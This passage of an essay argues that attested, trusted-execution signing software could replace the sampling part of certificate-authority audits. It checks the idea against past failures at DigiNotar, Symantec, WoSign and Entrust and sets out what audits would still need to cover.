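2. A second attested program, which does the signing, checks the first program's attestation and confirms that the authorisation is recent and of a permitted kind.
3. A separate custodian releases the authority's signing key to the second program only if its measurement is on a short public list.
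4. The second program signs the certificate and supplies evidence of which software and which rules produced it.

Anyone could rebuild both programs from public source code and compare the measurements. The evidence would cover every certificate, whereas an auditor sees only a sample. It would also be available immediately rather than months later.

The record of past failures gives a rough idea of what this would have prevented:

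| Failure | Would attested issuance have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| DigiNotar's intruder | Probably, unless the intruder found a flaw in the approved programs |
| Symantec's test certificates | Yes, if staff had no other way to use the signing key |
| WoSign's backdating | Only if the programs used a clock that WoSign couldn't change |
| Entrust's delays in revoking faulty certificates | No, because managers made that decision after the certificates existed |

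Attested software therefore seems able to replace the part of the audit that samples issuance records, but not the rest. Unmitigated Risk still calls for auditors to judge whether the published rules are sensible, whether the source matches the running program and whether staff follow procedures that the hardware can't measure. The first program also depends on outside information to decide who controls a domain, and an attacker who can redirect internet traffic may be able to feed it false information. The custodian must also be independent, because an authority that held its own key could sign with any program.

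The authority also owns the machines, so it could attack the hardware as TEE.fail and WireTap demonstrated. It would gain less from doing so than O would, because a certificate produced with forged evidence would still have to appear in the public logs before browsers accepted it, and the domain's owner could recognise it there.
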